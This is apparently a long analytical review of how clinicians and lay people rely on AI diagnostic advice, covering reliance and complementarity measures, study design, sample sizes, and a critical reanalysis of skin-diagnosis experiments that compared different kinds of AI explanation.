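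| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 620 | 620 | 620 |
| AI right, user wrong | 230 | 150 | 190 |
| AI wrong, user right | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 820 | 830 |

Explanations raise the dyad's overall accuracy from 82.0% to 83.0%. When the AI is right, accuracy rises from 90.6% (770 of 850) to 95.3% (810 of 850). When the AI is wrong, it falls from 33.3% (50 of 150) to 13.3% (20 of 150). The totals alone would make the explanations look slightly helpful, although users who saw them corrected 30 fewer of the AI's errors.

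### Reliance rates

Advice can only change a decision usefully when the AI and the user disagree. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define one rate for each of the two middle rows of the table. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switched to the right answer, counting only cases where the user was wrong at first and the AI was right. In the example, explanations raise it from 150 in 230 (65.2%) to 190 in 230 (82.6%). Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the user kept the right answer, counting only cases where the user was right at first and the AI was wrong. Explanations lower it from 50 in 80 (62.5%) to 20 in 80 (25.0%).

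To calculate either rate, the researcher has to ask the user for an answer before showing the AI's advice, because agreement alone doesn't show reliance. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases where the user's first answer matches the AI's output. If the user keeps that answer, it is unclear whether she relied on herself or the AI, and if she changes it, she relied on neither.

The names for these outcomes vary. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which compares several schemes, replacing a wrong answer with the AI's right one is "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. If a study publishes the counts, readers can apply whichever scheme they prefer.

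The reliance rates also help explain a low a₀. In the example, unaided users answer correctly in 80 of the 150 cases the AI gets wrong, or 53.3%, and without explanations they keep 62.5% of those correct answers, which gives the a₀ of 33.3%. A dermatologist can therefore have a low a₀ because she gives up correct answers too easily or because she seldom has the correct answer to begin with. More training in dermatology would help if she seldom has the correct answer, but might do little to stop her giving up correct ones.

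Together the two rates measure how selective users are. Without explanations, users in the example switch to the AI's answer in 65.2% of the disagreements where it is right and in 37.5% of those where it is wrong, a gap of 27.7 points. With explanations they switch in 82.6% and 75.0%, a gap of 7.6 points. They become much worse at telling good advice from bad, yet their accuracy rises. This is possible because the AI is right in 230 of the 310 disagreements, so following it more often raises accuracy even for users who are barely selective.

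Schemmer and colleagues applied their rates in an experiment with 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's prediction, and the other also saw highlighted words. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance (P = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them, which was not a significant difference. They infer that the highlights did not simply make people follow the AI more, because that would have significantly reduced self-reliance. The data are too imprecise to support this inference. Their test result implies a margin of error of about 8 points, so the highlights could have lowered self-reliance by as much as 10 points.

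*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports an experiment with results closer to the invented example. Participants who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw only feature-based explanations. Their relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than that of participants who saw no explanation.

Some studies record only how often users follow the AI, which is a weak indicator of accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and users who follow it two-thirds of the time. The users are right in every case if they override the AI exactly when it is wrong, but in one case in three if they override it only when it is right.

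### Complementarity

Ferrario and colleagues define complementarity as a yes-or-no property that a dyad has if it beats both the user alone and the AI alone on a given set of cases. In the example, unaided users make 300 errors and the AI makes 150. The dyad makes 180 errors without explanations and 170 with them. In both conditions it does far better than the unaided user but worse than the AI, so patients would have done better if the users had accepted every AI output.

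Bansal and colleagues found the same shortfall in earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations. One study concerned the risk of hypoxaemia, a dangerous lack of oxygen in the blood. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, people alone scored 0.66, people with an explained AI 0.78 and the AI alone 0.81. Explanations may well have helped in such studies, but mostly by moving people's decisions closer to those of a better-performing AI. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their dyads achieved complementarity both with and without explanations.

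The user and the AI must each make some mistakes that the other can correct. In the example, a user who switched in all 230 cases where switching helped and held firm in all 80 where it would have hurt would be right 930 times, so the dyad can improve on the AI by at most 80 cases. Medicine seems to offer room for such improvement. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) compared five chest X-ray models with radiologists' written reports on the same images. Each model contained useful information that the reports lacked, and vice versa. The analysis combined the two statistically, so it doesn't show that a radiologist looking at a model's output would know which parts of it to use.

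### What happens when the AI gets worse

Suppose the AI's accuracy, p, falls from 85% to 70% while a₁ and a₀ stay the same. The formula then gives an accuracy of 73.4% for the dyad without explanations (0.70 × 90.6% + 0.30 × 33.3%) and 70.7% for the dyad with them, reversing the earlier ranking. The two dyads are equally accurate when the AI's accuracy is about 81%, and below that, explanations lower the dyad's accuracy.

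| Who decides | AI accuracy 85% | AI accuracy 70% | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 85.0% | 70.0% | −15.0 |
| Dyad with explanations | 83.0% | 70.7% | −12.3 |
| Dyad without explanations | 82.0% | 73.4% | −8.6 |
| Unaided users | 70.0% | 67.1% | −2.9 |

Both dyads are now more accurate than the AI and the unaided users, so they have become complementary even though they make many more errors than before. The dyad without explanations is more accurate than the AI whenever the AI's accuracy is below 78%, and the dyad with explanations whenever it is below 74%. Complementarity can therefore depend as much on the AI's accuracy as on how well the user works with the AI.

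In the last row, unaided users get worse as the AI does, even though they never see the AI. This follows from the assumption that conditional accuracy stays fixed. In the example, the cases that the AI gets wrong are also harder for people, so lowering p while keeping every conditional figure fixed means that the clinic now sees more of these hard cases. That could happen if it started to receive referrals from another region.

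A faulty software update would be different because the cases would stay the same. Suppose the update makes the AI fail in 150 randomly chosen cases that it used to get right. Unaided users are still right in 70% of all cases, but they are now right in a larger share of the cases the AI gets wrong. If the two reliance rates don't change, the dyad without explanations is right in about 75% of cases and the dyad with explanations in about 71%. The ranking still reverses, by a slightly wider margin, but a₀ changes.

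Users may also change their behaviour. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to detect lies with AI advisors of different quality. Those who knew how accurate their advisor was relied on it less and avoided the losses that bad advice would have caused. The kind of error also matters. When the AI was wrong, Bansal and colleagues' explanations lowered accuracy in two of their three tasks but raised it by 5% in the third, which used book reviews. Most people working alone judged those reviews correctly, so the AI's mistakes may have been obvious enough to make them wary. The formula is therefore useful for working out what a given a₀ would imply, but it is risky to use it to predict what will happen in a real clinic after an update.

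### Robustness to a named change

Ferrario and Loi left robustness undefined, and calculating it requires specifying what changes. The dyad's robustness to that change is its accuracy afterward minus its accuracy before, with everything else kept as similar as possible. When the AI's accuracy falls to 70%, the dyad's accuracy falls by 12.3 points with explanations and 8.6 points without them. At least six kinds of change matter to patients.

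| What changes | What to compare |
| --- | --- |
| AI errors | The same users with a more accurate and a less accurate AI |
| Case mix | Clinics with few and many melanomas, or patients with light and dark skin |
| Explanation | The same AI output with a good explanation, a misleading one or none |
| User | Different dermatologists, or novices and specialists, on the same cases |
| Order of advice | Users who see the AI's output before or after making their own diagnosis |
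| Time | The same clinic at launch and a year later |

Several of these can change together. When a clinic begins to treat more patients with dark skin, its case mix changes, and its AI will also make more errors if it was trained mostly on light skin. Users can add to the problem because people tend to neglect how common a disease is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore recorded how often lay users chose a cold, influenza or dengue before and after advice from either a balanced or an unbalanced model. An overall accuracy figure wouldn't show whether the users' bias and the model's were in the same direction.

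A single robustness score combining all six comparisons would be hard to use. A user who accepts every AI output is unaffected by explanations and by the order of advice, and gets the same results as any other user who does so. Her dyad would do well on three of the six comparisons, even though every AI error would reach the patient. An unaided user is robust to any change in the AI but is wrong 30% of the time. How much a hospital should worry about each change also depends on its plans. For example, one that is about to replace its software needs to know about AI errors first.

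Averages over patients have the same weakness. Ferrario and colleagues warn that a dyad can be complementary overall but fail in a subgroup. Suppose a dyad beats both the user and the AI by 3 points on 900 patients with light skin but falls 10 points short of the AI on 100 patients with dark skin. It would still beat the AI by 1.7 points overall.

### Study designs

The baseline for evaluating an explanation is the same AI output without the explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, call the gain over this baseline the behavioural value of the explanation. In the worked example, it is 1 point. A study that compared users who had both the AI's advice and the explanation with unaided users would find a gain of 13 points, but 12 of those points come from the advice alone.

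Even with the right comparison, higher accuracy doesn't show that users learnt anything from the content of an explanation. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which some participants saw highlights on the words that mattered to the AI and others saw highlights on random words. The real highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and the random ones by 7, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, so anything that made participants follow it more often would have improved their results. Like a placebo group in a drug trial, a group that sees meaningless explanations is useful because it helps separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of showing any explanation at all.

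In a parallel-group design, researchers randomly assign each user to work either with or without explanations. Bansal and colleagues used this design with around 100 people in each group. They showed the AI's confidence to every group that had the AI, so that confidence could not account for the difference between those with and without explanations. However, the groups may differ from the start. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, the group with explanations was 1.7 points less accurate than the other before anyone saw advice, and 2.4 points more accurate afterwards. Because the researchers had recorded the first answers, they could compare how much each group improved.

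In a crossover design, every user works both with and without explanations, and half of them start with each. Dr Weber serves as her own comparison, so it no longer matters that she is better than Dr Rossi. She might remember the lesions from the first round, so researchers leave a washout period of several weeks or use different lesions. A washout can't remove what she has learnt about the AI. If she learnt from the heat maps that it misreads pen marks, she will still know this when she works without them, and the study will underestimate the effect of the explanations. Running the conditions in one fixed order, as Chanda and colleagues did with their three phases, is worse because any gain from practice then counts as a gain from the later condition.

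Radiologists often have every reader assess every case, a design known as multi-reader multi-case. If 20 dermatologists each diagnose the same 100 lesions, the researchers can see which lesions are hard for everyone and which dermatologists struggle with lesions that others find easy. But they learn much less from these 2,000 decisions than they would from 2,000 decisions by different people about different lesions. Adding more dermatologists provides no new information about how people would diagnose other lesions.

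This matters most for a₀. Bansal and colleagues' participants each judged the same 50 beer reviews, and the AI misjudged 8 of them. A group of 100 people therefore made about 800 decisions on wrong advice, but all of those decisions involved the same 8 mistakes. If those mistakes were unusually easy or hard to spot, we can infer little from the result about how people would handle the AI's other mistakes.

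A statistical model can take account of this by giving each reader and each case an effect of its own:

log-odds of a correct decision = β₀ + β₁E + β₂W + β₃(E × W) + reader effect + case effect

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance that the decision is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. E is 1 if the user sees an explanation and 0 otherwise, and W is 1 if the AI is wrong and 0 otherwise. The term β₁ is the effect of explanations when the AI is right, and β₁ + β₃ is their effect when it is wrong. The reader effect is positive for a good dermatologist, and the case effect is negative for a difficult lesion. If explanations help some dermatologists and confuse others, the model also needs a separate explanation effect for each reader, because an average would hide the difference. With few readers or few AI errors, the estimates will have appropriately wide margins of error.

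### How many cases a study needs

Estimating one clinician's accuracy requires about 1.96² × A(1 − A) / d² independent cases, where A is the expected accuracy and d is the acceptable margin of error at 95% confidence. For an expected accuracy of 85% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 196 cases, which a busy dermatologist might see in a few weeks.

Estimating her a₀ takes much longer because it requires cases where the AI was wrong. If a₀ is near 50% and a margin of error of 10 percentage points is acceptable, the formula gives about 96 such cases. The more accurate the AI is, the more ordinary cases she must work through to meet that many errors. She would need about 640 if the AI errs 15% of the time and more than 1,900 if it errs 5% of the time, and every case needs a reference standard.

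*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how uncertain results of this kind can be. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and in 37.7% with them. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.69 to 1.20. Relative to the 40.0% baseline, this means an override rate of roughly 32% to 44% with explanations, so explanations may have reduced overrides of wrong advice by as much as a fifth or increased them by as much as a tenth.

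Overall accuracy can be even harder to compare. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 1-point difference in the worked example, a study with parallel groups would need roughly 23,000 independent decisions per group. To detect the fall in a₀ from 33.3% to 13.3%, it would need only about 70 AI errors per group, which would occur in fewer than 500 ordinary cases. A moderate-sized study that measured only overall accuracy would probably report that explanations made no difference.

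Researchers often save time by selecting extra cases that the AI gets wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they chose the reviews so that it was right on about half of those each participant saw. This gives better estimates of a₀ and relative self-reliance, but in a study of fixed length it leaves fewer cases for estimating relative AI reliance. The overall accuracy in the experiment also no longer describes normal use. One can put a₁ and a₀ back into the formula with the AI's usual accuracy, but this assumes that participants behave the same with an AI that is wrong half the time as with one that is seldom wrong. Schemmer and colleagues gave no feedback during the main task, so their participants had little chance to notice how often the AI was wrong. Clinicians who are experts in the task might notice quickly.

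### Comparison with an ideal decision-maker

All the measures so far compare decisions with what turned out to be true. Some researchers instead compare them with what an ideal decision-maker could have done with the same information. A dermatologist who removes a lesion with a 30% chance of being melanoma has not made a poor decision just because the pathologist finds a benign mole.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, conclude that a study can call its participants' decisions flawed only if they had enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice. Participants need to know how common each outcome is, how the AI's output relates to the truth (from its accuracy or a set of worked examples, say) and how the researchers will score them. Hullman and colleagues found 39 recent studies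 that criticised people's AI-assisted decisions, and only 10 met this standard.

Schemmer and colleagues describe the low relative AI reliance of 29.6% in their experiment as a severe share of under-reliance. But their participants had only a general idea of how the AI worked and no figures on its performance, and it was right in only half the cases they saw. When two answers are equally common, an AI with that accuracy is no better than random guessing. A participant who ignored it would have lost no accuracy on average, but would have scored 0% on relative AI reliance.

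*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses an ideal decision-maker to define a scale for a dyad's score. The bottom of the scale, the rational baseline, is the score of the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the user's own first answer. The top, the rational benchmark, is the score of someone who sees the case, the user's answer and the AI's output, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the one more likely to be right. The paper divides the gap between the benchmark and the dyad's actual score into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

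In the worked example, the baseline is the AI's 850 correct answers. The benchmark is 930, the score of a user who always picks the right answer when either they or the AI has it, although even an ideal user could not achieve this without knowing the answers. Without explanations, users switch to the AI's answer in 180 of the 310 disagreements. If they had chosen those 180 perfectly, they would have been right 880 times, so they lose 50 cases by switching too rarely (reliance loss). They are actually right 820 times, so they lose another 60 by switching in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). With explanations, they switch 250 times, and the best possible score at that rate is 910. Reliance loss falls to 20 cases and discrimination loss rises to 80. The net improvement is 10 cases, the same 1 point as before, and it came only from users following the AI more often.

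Guo and colleagues applied the method to Bansal and colleagues' data on logic questions from a law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues had attributed the lack of benefit from explanations to over-reliance on the AI. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. If the same holds in medicine, teaching clinicians to be more sceptical of AI in general would do little good, and they would need help recognising the cases where it fails.

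In their work on the value of explanations, Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation can't improve the score of an ideal decision-maker who already has the full case and the AI's prediction, because the computer produces the explanation from those two things. But no dermatologist extracts everything from a photograph, so a heat map can still lead her to grey pigment that she overlooked. An explanation's usefulness therefore depends on what a particular user would otherwise miss, which will differ between a specialist and a general practitioner.

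### Errors with unequal costs

Accuracy treats a missed melanoma and an unnecessary excision as equal errors, though few patients would consider them equally bad. If the dermatologist who missed 20 of 100 melanomas and misjudged 90 of 900 benign lesions used a different AI, and then missed 40 melanomas but misjudged only 50 benign lesions, her accuracy would rise from 89% to 91%. But if one missed melanoma is as bad as ten unnecessary excisions, the total harm would rise from the equivalent of 290 unnecessary excisions to 450. The new AI is the better choice only if a missed melanoma is less than twice as bad as an unnecessary excision.

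Guo and colleagues build such weights into a decision about a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a biopsy that finds none scores 0, and doing no biopsy scores ε, a fixed number between 0 and 1. The best policy is to do a biopsy when the probability of disease is above ε. If a missed disease is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, ε is 1/11, so a physician should do a biopsy when the probability is above about 9%. In their demonstration with chest X-rays, they set ε at 0.5, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad. That value is convenient for a demonstration, but a hospital would have to choose its own before using the results.

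How to read a₀ also depends on whether some errors are more harmful than others. Suppose that 30 of the AI's 150 errors are missed melanomas and 120 are false alarms. A dermatologist who corrects 20 false alarms and no missed melanomas has an a₀ of 13.3%, the same as one who corrects 20 missed melanomas and no false alarms. A study of melanoma diagnosis should therefore report a₀ separately for the two kinds of AI error, and it needs enough errors of each kind to do so.

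## Skin diagnosis by lay people and primary care physicians

Two experiments by Xu and colleagues provide data for many of these calculations on real skin images. In one, 623 lay people judged whether moles were melanomas. In the other, 153 primary care physicians named the disease shown in a photograph. All participants answered with and without an AI's advice, and they were randomly assigned the kind of explanation that came with it.

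*Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, and the December 2025 preprint gives the detailed figures. The published abstract, reproduced in Stanford University's *All Publications*, reports the same participant numbers and main findings but weakens one claim. The preprint's abstract says that showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, while the published abstract says only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stick to the first answer one sees. The preprint also describes 320 medical students who did the physicians' task. Neither abstract mentions them, but *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article about the published study from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, does.

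### The two tasks

The lay participants first read a short tutorial on the ABCDE rule for spotting melanoma (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolution) and practised on two examples. Each then judged 12 photographs from a pool of 82, which was split evenly between melanomas and nevi and between light and dark skin. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on 10 and wrong on 2 for every participant. This accuracy of 83.3% was close to the 85.0% balanced accuracy the AI had achieved in testing.

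The physicians typed as many as three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, with the most likely one first. Ten showed atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that clears up by itself), Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a cancer of the immune system that appears in the skin). The researchers picked these four because physicians in earlier work had diagnosed them less accurately in dark skin. The AI was right on about 9.5 of the 12 photographs.

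The reference standard was the diagnosis experts had assigned to each image, in some cases after a biopsy. Nobody could examine the patient or ask about symptoms.

Some participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others got a heat map, three similar images or a written rationale from GPT-4V. Half of the eight groups answered alone first and then again with the AI. The other half saw the AI's advice from the start and then reconsidered with the advice hidden. Reconsidering changed lay people's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.9 to 1.3), so it probably explains little of the improvement in the groups that answered alone first. The before-and-after comparisons below come from those groups.

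### Lay people gained more and lost more with rationales

Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI, a gain of 6.1 points (4.9 to 7.4). The table shows the change from their first answers in percentage points.

| What lay people saw | All cases (95% interval) | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 (2.3 to 7.3) | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.4 (2.8 to 8.1) | +9.5 | −15.3 |
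| Similar images | +6.3 (3.9 to 8.7) | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language-model rationale | +7.7 (5.3 to 10.1) | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The rationales had the best results overall and the worst when the AI was wrong, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Their overall advantage over the prediction alone was 2.9 points (P = 0.10). Their advantage was 5.1 points (−2.4 to 12.6) when the AI was right, and their disadvantage was 6.2 points (−1.3 to 13.7) when it was wrong. None of these differences is significant by itself, but the sum of the last two, 11.3 points (1.0 to 21.6, P = 0.03), is significant. This sum measures how much wider the gap between results with good and bad advice was with rationales than with the prediction alone, and it is the main support for calling rationales a "double-edged sword". It was one of three comparisons with the prediction-only group, and it would not pass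 the stricter threshold of 0.017 that is often used for three tests.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, told Zewe that the model hurts performance more when it is wrong than it helps when it is right. This is partly because lay people were right about 70% of the time on their own, so correct advice could fix at most about 30 answers in 100, while wrong advice could spoil about 70.

If lay people's first answers were equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong, those shown rationales corrected a net 13.4 of 30 wrong answers (45%) when it was right and gave up a net 21.1 of 70 right answers (30%) when it was wrong. With the prediction alone, the figures are 29% and 21%. The rationales made people follow the AI more in both cases, but the gap between the two rates grew from 8 points to 15. The images the AI got wrong may also be harder for people to judge. If lay people were at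 first right on only half of them, the gap still grew, from 3 points to 9. So the rationales increased over-reliance, but they did not clearly make lay people worse at telling good advice from bad.

Nearly all of the improvement with the AI came from nevi. Accuracy rose by 11.1 points (9.1 to 13.2) on nevi and by 0.5 points (−1.2 to 2.3) on melanomas. Lay people mistook fewer nevi for melanomas, but they found hardly any more melanomas. Outside the experiment, where most moles are benign, the AI would improve overall accuracy even more but would still leave about as many melanomas undetected as without it.

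The results for wrong advice don't separate missed melanomas from false alarms. The difference is especially important for people using an app at home, because someone who mistakes a melanoma for a nevus may not see a doctor at all.

### Why poor rationales still persuaded

Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative the explanations were. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people shown rationales gained 9.3 points more than those shown similar images (P = 0.04) and 11.3 points more than those shown heat maps (P = 0.02). Their trust helped them in these cases because the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rationales also weakened the match between lay people's confidence and their accuracy.

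The instructions to GPT-4V may have contributed. Xu and colleagues told it to write short bullet points, follow the ABCDE rule, list only criteria it was certain of and add nothing else. This left no room for doubt or for features that counted against the diagnosis. The text also used vocabulary that participants had just learnt in the tutorial, which could have made it easier to believe. The researchers acknowledge that the instructions may have produced a confident tone. A rationale that gave evidence for and against the diagnosis might have had a different effect, and so might one from a newer model, since the experiments took place in 2024.

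### A less accurate AI

We can estimate how lay people would do with a better or worse AI by putting the conditional changes into the formula for overall accuracy. The figures are percentage-point changes from their accuracy without the AI.

| AI accuracy | Prediction and confidence | Language-model rationale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | +7.4 | +11.7 |
| 85% | +5.1 | +8.2 |
| 70% | +1.6 | +3.1 |
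| 60% | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 |

Lay people are more accurate with the rationales than with the prediction alone unless the AI's accuracy falls to about 58%, at which point they would do better without any advice. On accuracy alone, rationales would therefore be the better choice with any AI worth using. But they are less robust, since a fall in the AI's accuracy from 85% to 60% lowers lay people's accuracy by 8.6 points with rationales and 5.8 with the prediction alone.

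Every participant in the experiment faced the same error rate, so the data don't show whether conditional accuracy stays fixed when that rate changes, as the formula assumes. The estimates also have wide margins of error because they are calculated from conditional accuracy figures that do.

The lay dyads did not achieve complementarity, since they scored 75.8%, well below the AI's 83.3%. The researchers examined individual images and found some room for complementarity. The AI did better on subtle cases, while people did better when a disease looked atypical or the photograph contained something unexpected.

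### Physicians followed the AI too little

Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and one of their three diagnoses was right in 16.1%. The AI's advice raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 points, to about 33% and 60%. The AI's own diagnosis was right in about 80% of cases, so physicians would have done far better by always giving it as their first diagnosis.

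The larger rise in the second figure suggests that many physicians added the AI's diagnosis to their list without putting it first. This might be sensible in a clinic, where a physician can order tests for several possibilities, but by the experiment's measures it was widespread under-reliance on the AI.

| What physicians saw | First diagnosis right (95% interval) | Any of three right (95% interval) |
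| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and confidence | +25.8 (16.8 to 34.9) | +45.0 (35.2 to 54.8) |
| Heat map | +21.6 (12.7 to 30.5) | +48.8 (39.2 to 58.4) |
| Similar images | +21.0 (11.2 to 30.7) | +43.8 (33.3 to 54.3) |
| Language-model rationale | +17.7 (9.0 to 26.4) | +36.9 (27.5 to 46.3) |

Zewe's report that clinicians did best with the prediction alone is true of their first diagnosis, but they did best with heat maps when all three diagnoses are counted, and the intervals overlap a lot. Clinicians did worst with rationales on both measures. On the first diagnosis, they scored 8.1 points lower with rationales than with the prediction alone, but the interval runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better, so the difference could be chance.

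Rationales may have helped physicians recognize when their own diagnoses were likely to be wrong. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with rationales and 0.08 without the AI (P = 0.02). If this holds up in a larger group, rationales could help physicians decide when to refer a patient to a dermatologist. The physicians said whether they would refer each patient, but the main analysis concerns their diagnoses.

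### Did physicians resist bad advice?

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any of the explanations. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors, and Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a firewall. I don't think the experiment can support this.

The physicians had very few right answers to lose. If half of them were in the groups that answered alone first, and each saw about 2.5 AI errors, they made roughly 190 decisions on wrong advice. If 11.5% of their first answers to those cases were right, they had about 22 right answers, or five or six for each kind of explanation. The interval for rationales compared with the prediction alone runs from 9 points worse to 15 points better. For physicians who start at 11.5%, a result 9 points worse would mean losing most of their right answers.

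The scoring also hides over-reliance. A physician might type "psoriasis" for a Lyme disease rash, see the AI's wrong suggestion of atopic dermatitis and change her answer to that. She has followed bad advice, but both answers score zero. This couldn't happen in the lay experiment, because there were only two possible answers and anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer gave up a right one. To find out whether physicians resist the AI's errors, the researchers would need to count how often physicians adopted its wrong diagnosis, whatever they had typed before.

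Lay people might look just as resilient on an open-ended task, because their accuracy without AI is also too low for bad advice to reduce it much. Lutton (2026) reports on a randomised study in *JAMA Dermatology* in which lay people named skin conditions from photographs. They were right in 7.9% of cases with a web search, 22.8% with an AI, and 36.2% with answers that secretly came from panels of dermatologists.

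### Expertise or a different task

The lay people did the melanoma task, and the physicians did a different one. The two groups also saw different images and AI models, and GPT-4V received different instructions for each group. Because the groups differed in much more than medical training, a direct comparison between them is weak evidence about expertise.

The medical students are a better comparison for the physicians because they did the same task. For this analysis, the researchers called participants "deferential" if they answered correctly only when the AI was right. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (0.4 to 13.0, P = 0.04). It was also 7.3 percentage points lower among people who knew more about skin disease (2.2 to 12.4, P = 0.005).

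The students may have followed the AI more than the physicians did, which would fit the idea that expertise protects people, or they may just have known fewer answers. The definition of deference can't separate these explanations, because it counts anyone who got every case wrong where the AI was wrong. A physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of being counted as deferential, and someone who knew less would have an even higher chance.

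The evidence on years of practice is also mixed. According to Columbia DBMI, resilience increased directly with clinical experience. In the preprint's analysis, people with 10 to 20 years of experience were less often deferential than those with 1 to 3 years, by 16.4 points (P = 0.02), but those with 5 to 10 years or more than 20 showed no clear difference. The data on participants' backgrounds may not be entirely reliable, since the age categories for the physicians include "under 18".

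A fairer test would give physicians and lay people the same melanoma task with the same advice. The physicians would answer many cases correctly before seeing the advice, so the results would show any correct answers they abandoned after seeing it.

### Unaided skill

Xu and colleagues also report that the people who most need help are the most vulnerable to bad advice. Deferential lay people had been right in 65.8% of cases on their own, compared with 72.5% for the others. This comparison is partly circular, although the claim sounds plausible.

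Lay people counted as deferential only if they ended up wrong on both images that the AI misjudged. Those two images were also among the 12 used to measure unaided accuracy. People who ended up right on at least one of them had probably been right about it from the start, which raised their unaided score. The 6.7-point difference amounts to 0.8 of an image out of 12, so these two images could account for all of it even if everyone were equally skilled. Comparing first answers on only the other ten images would avoid the problem.

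The same objection applies to the physicians, whose difference was larger, at 19.4 points (7.9 to 31.0).

### Seeing the advice first

The order of advice made no clear difference to final accuracy. Lay people who answered alone first ended up 0.5 points more accurate than those who saw the AI first (−1.7 to 2.6), and physicians who answered alone first ended up 2.0 points less accurate than physicians who saw the AI first (−9.1 to 5.0). The groups gave their final answers under slightly different conditions, because those who had seen the AI first answered with its advice hidden.

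Order may still have affected how people used the advice. Lay people deferred to the AI more often when its advice came first, by 7 to 10 points for each of the four kinds of explanation. The researchers tested each kind separately and found no significant difference, but the four estimates come from different people and are all in the same direction. They average roughly 9 points, with an interval of about 4 to 15, so the effect on lay people is probably real. Accuracy could still stay the same, because following the AI more often helps in the ten cases where it is right and hurts in the two where it is wrong.

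For physicians, the same average is about 8 points, with an interval that just includes zero. The largest difference was with rationales, where deference was 19 points more common when the AI came first. Columbia DBMI based its statement that rationales shown first produced particularly strong deference in physicians on this difference. But the eight groups averaged 19 physicians each, so 19 points is only three or four people. After adjustment, the difference fell to 12.1 points (−4.4 to 28.6). The softer wording of the published abstract fits these results better. Other clinical experiments have tested the order of advice in more detail.

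### Light and dark skin

Lay people working alone were 3.3 points more accurate on light skin than on dark skin (0.9 to 5.7). With the AI, the gap was 1.7 points (−0.7 to 4.1). For physicians, the gap was 4.6 points (−0.4 to 9.5) when working alone and 2.9 points (−2.0 to 7.9) with the AI. Xu and colleagues describe these changes as reducing disparities by 47% for lay people and 36% for physicians.

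Neither reduction is statistically significant, as tests of the change gave P values of 0.36 and 0.64. A gap that is significant before and not significant afterwards may have stayed the same. But the physicians' gap did become much smaller relative to their accuracy, from 4.6 points when they were right 11.5% of the time to 2.9 points when they were right a third of the time.

The researchers trained the melanoma model to perform similarly on all skin tones, which reduced the gap in its balanced accuracy from 9.1 points to 2.1. They then selected the images so that the AI's advice was about equally good for light and dark skin. The results therefore show how people might do with a fair and accurate AI.

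A less accurate AI can widen the gap. The preprint compares its results with an earlier experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues, in which physicians' disparities shrank with an AI that was 84% accurate and widened with one that was 47% accurate. The model in the preprint's own experiment with physicians was closer to the less accurate one, with a balanced accuracy of 47.8% on the four main diseases (48.7% on light skin and 43.1% on dark). The AI was right about 79% of the time in that experiment only because the researchers had selected images to produce that figure.

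### The AI's errors

This selection also affects the main result for physicians. Their gain came almost entirely from cases where the AI was right, where it was about 27 points. If they had behaved the same way with an AI that was right 47.8% of the time, their overall gain would have been about 13 points instead of 21.5. The lay experiment is more realistic in this respect because its error rate was close to the model's.

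The AI made enough errors to show that bad advice harmed lay people's decisions as a group. About 310 people answered alone first and received wrong advice twice each, which makes around 620 decisions on wrong advice, or 155 for each kind of explanation. That was too few to establish whether rationales did more harm than the prediction alone. These decisions also covered few distinct errors, about 14 if the AI misjudged the same share of the 82 images in the pool as it did in each participant's set.

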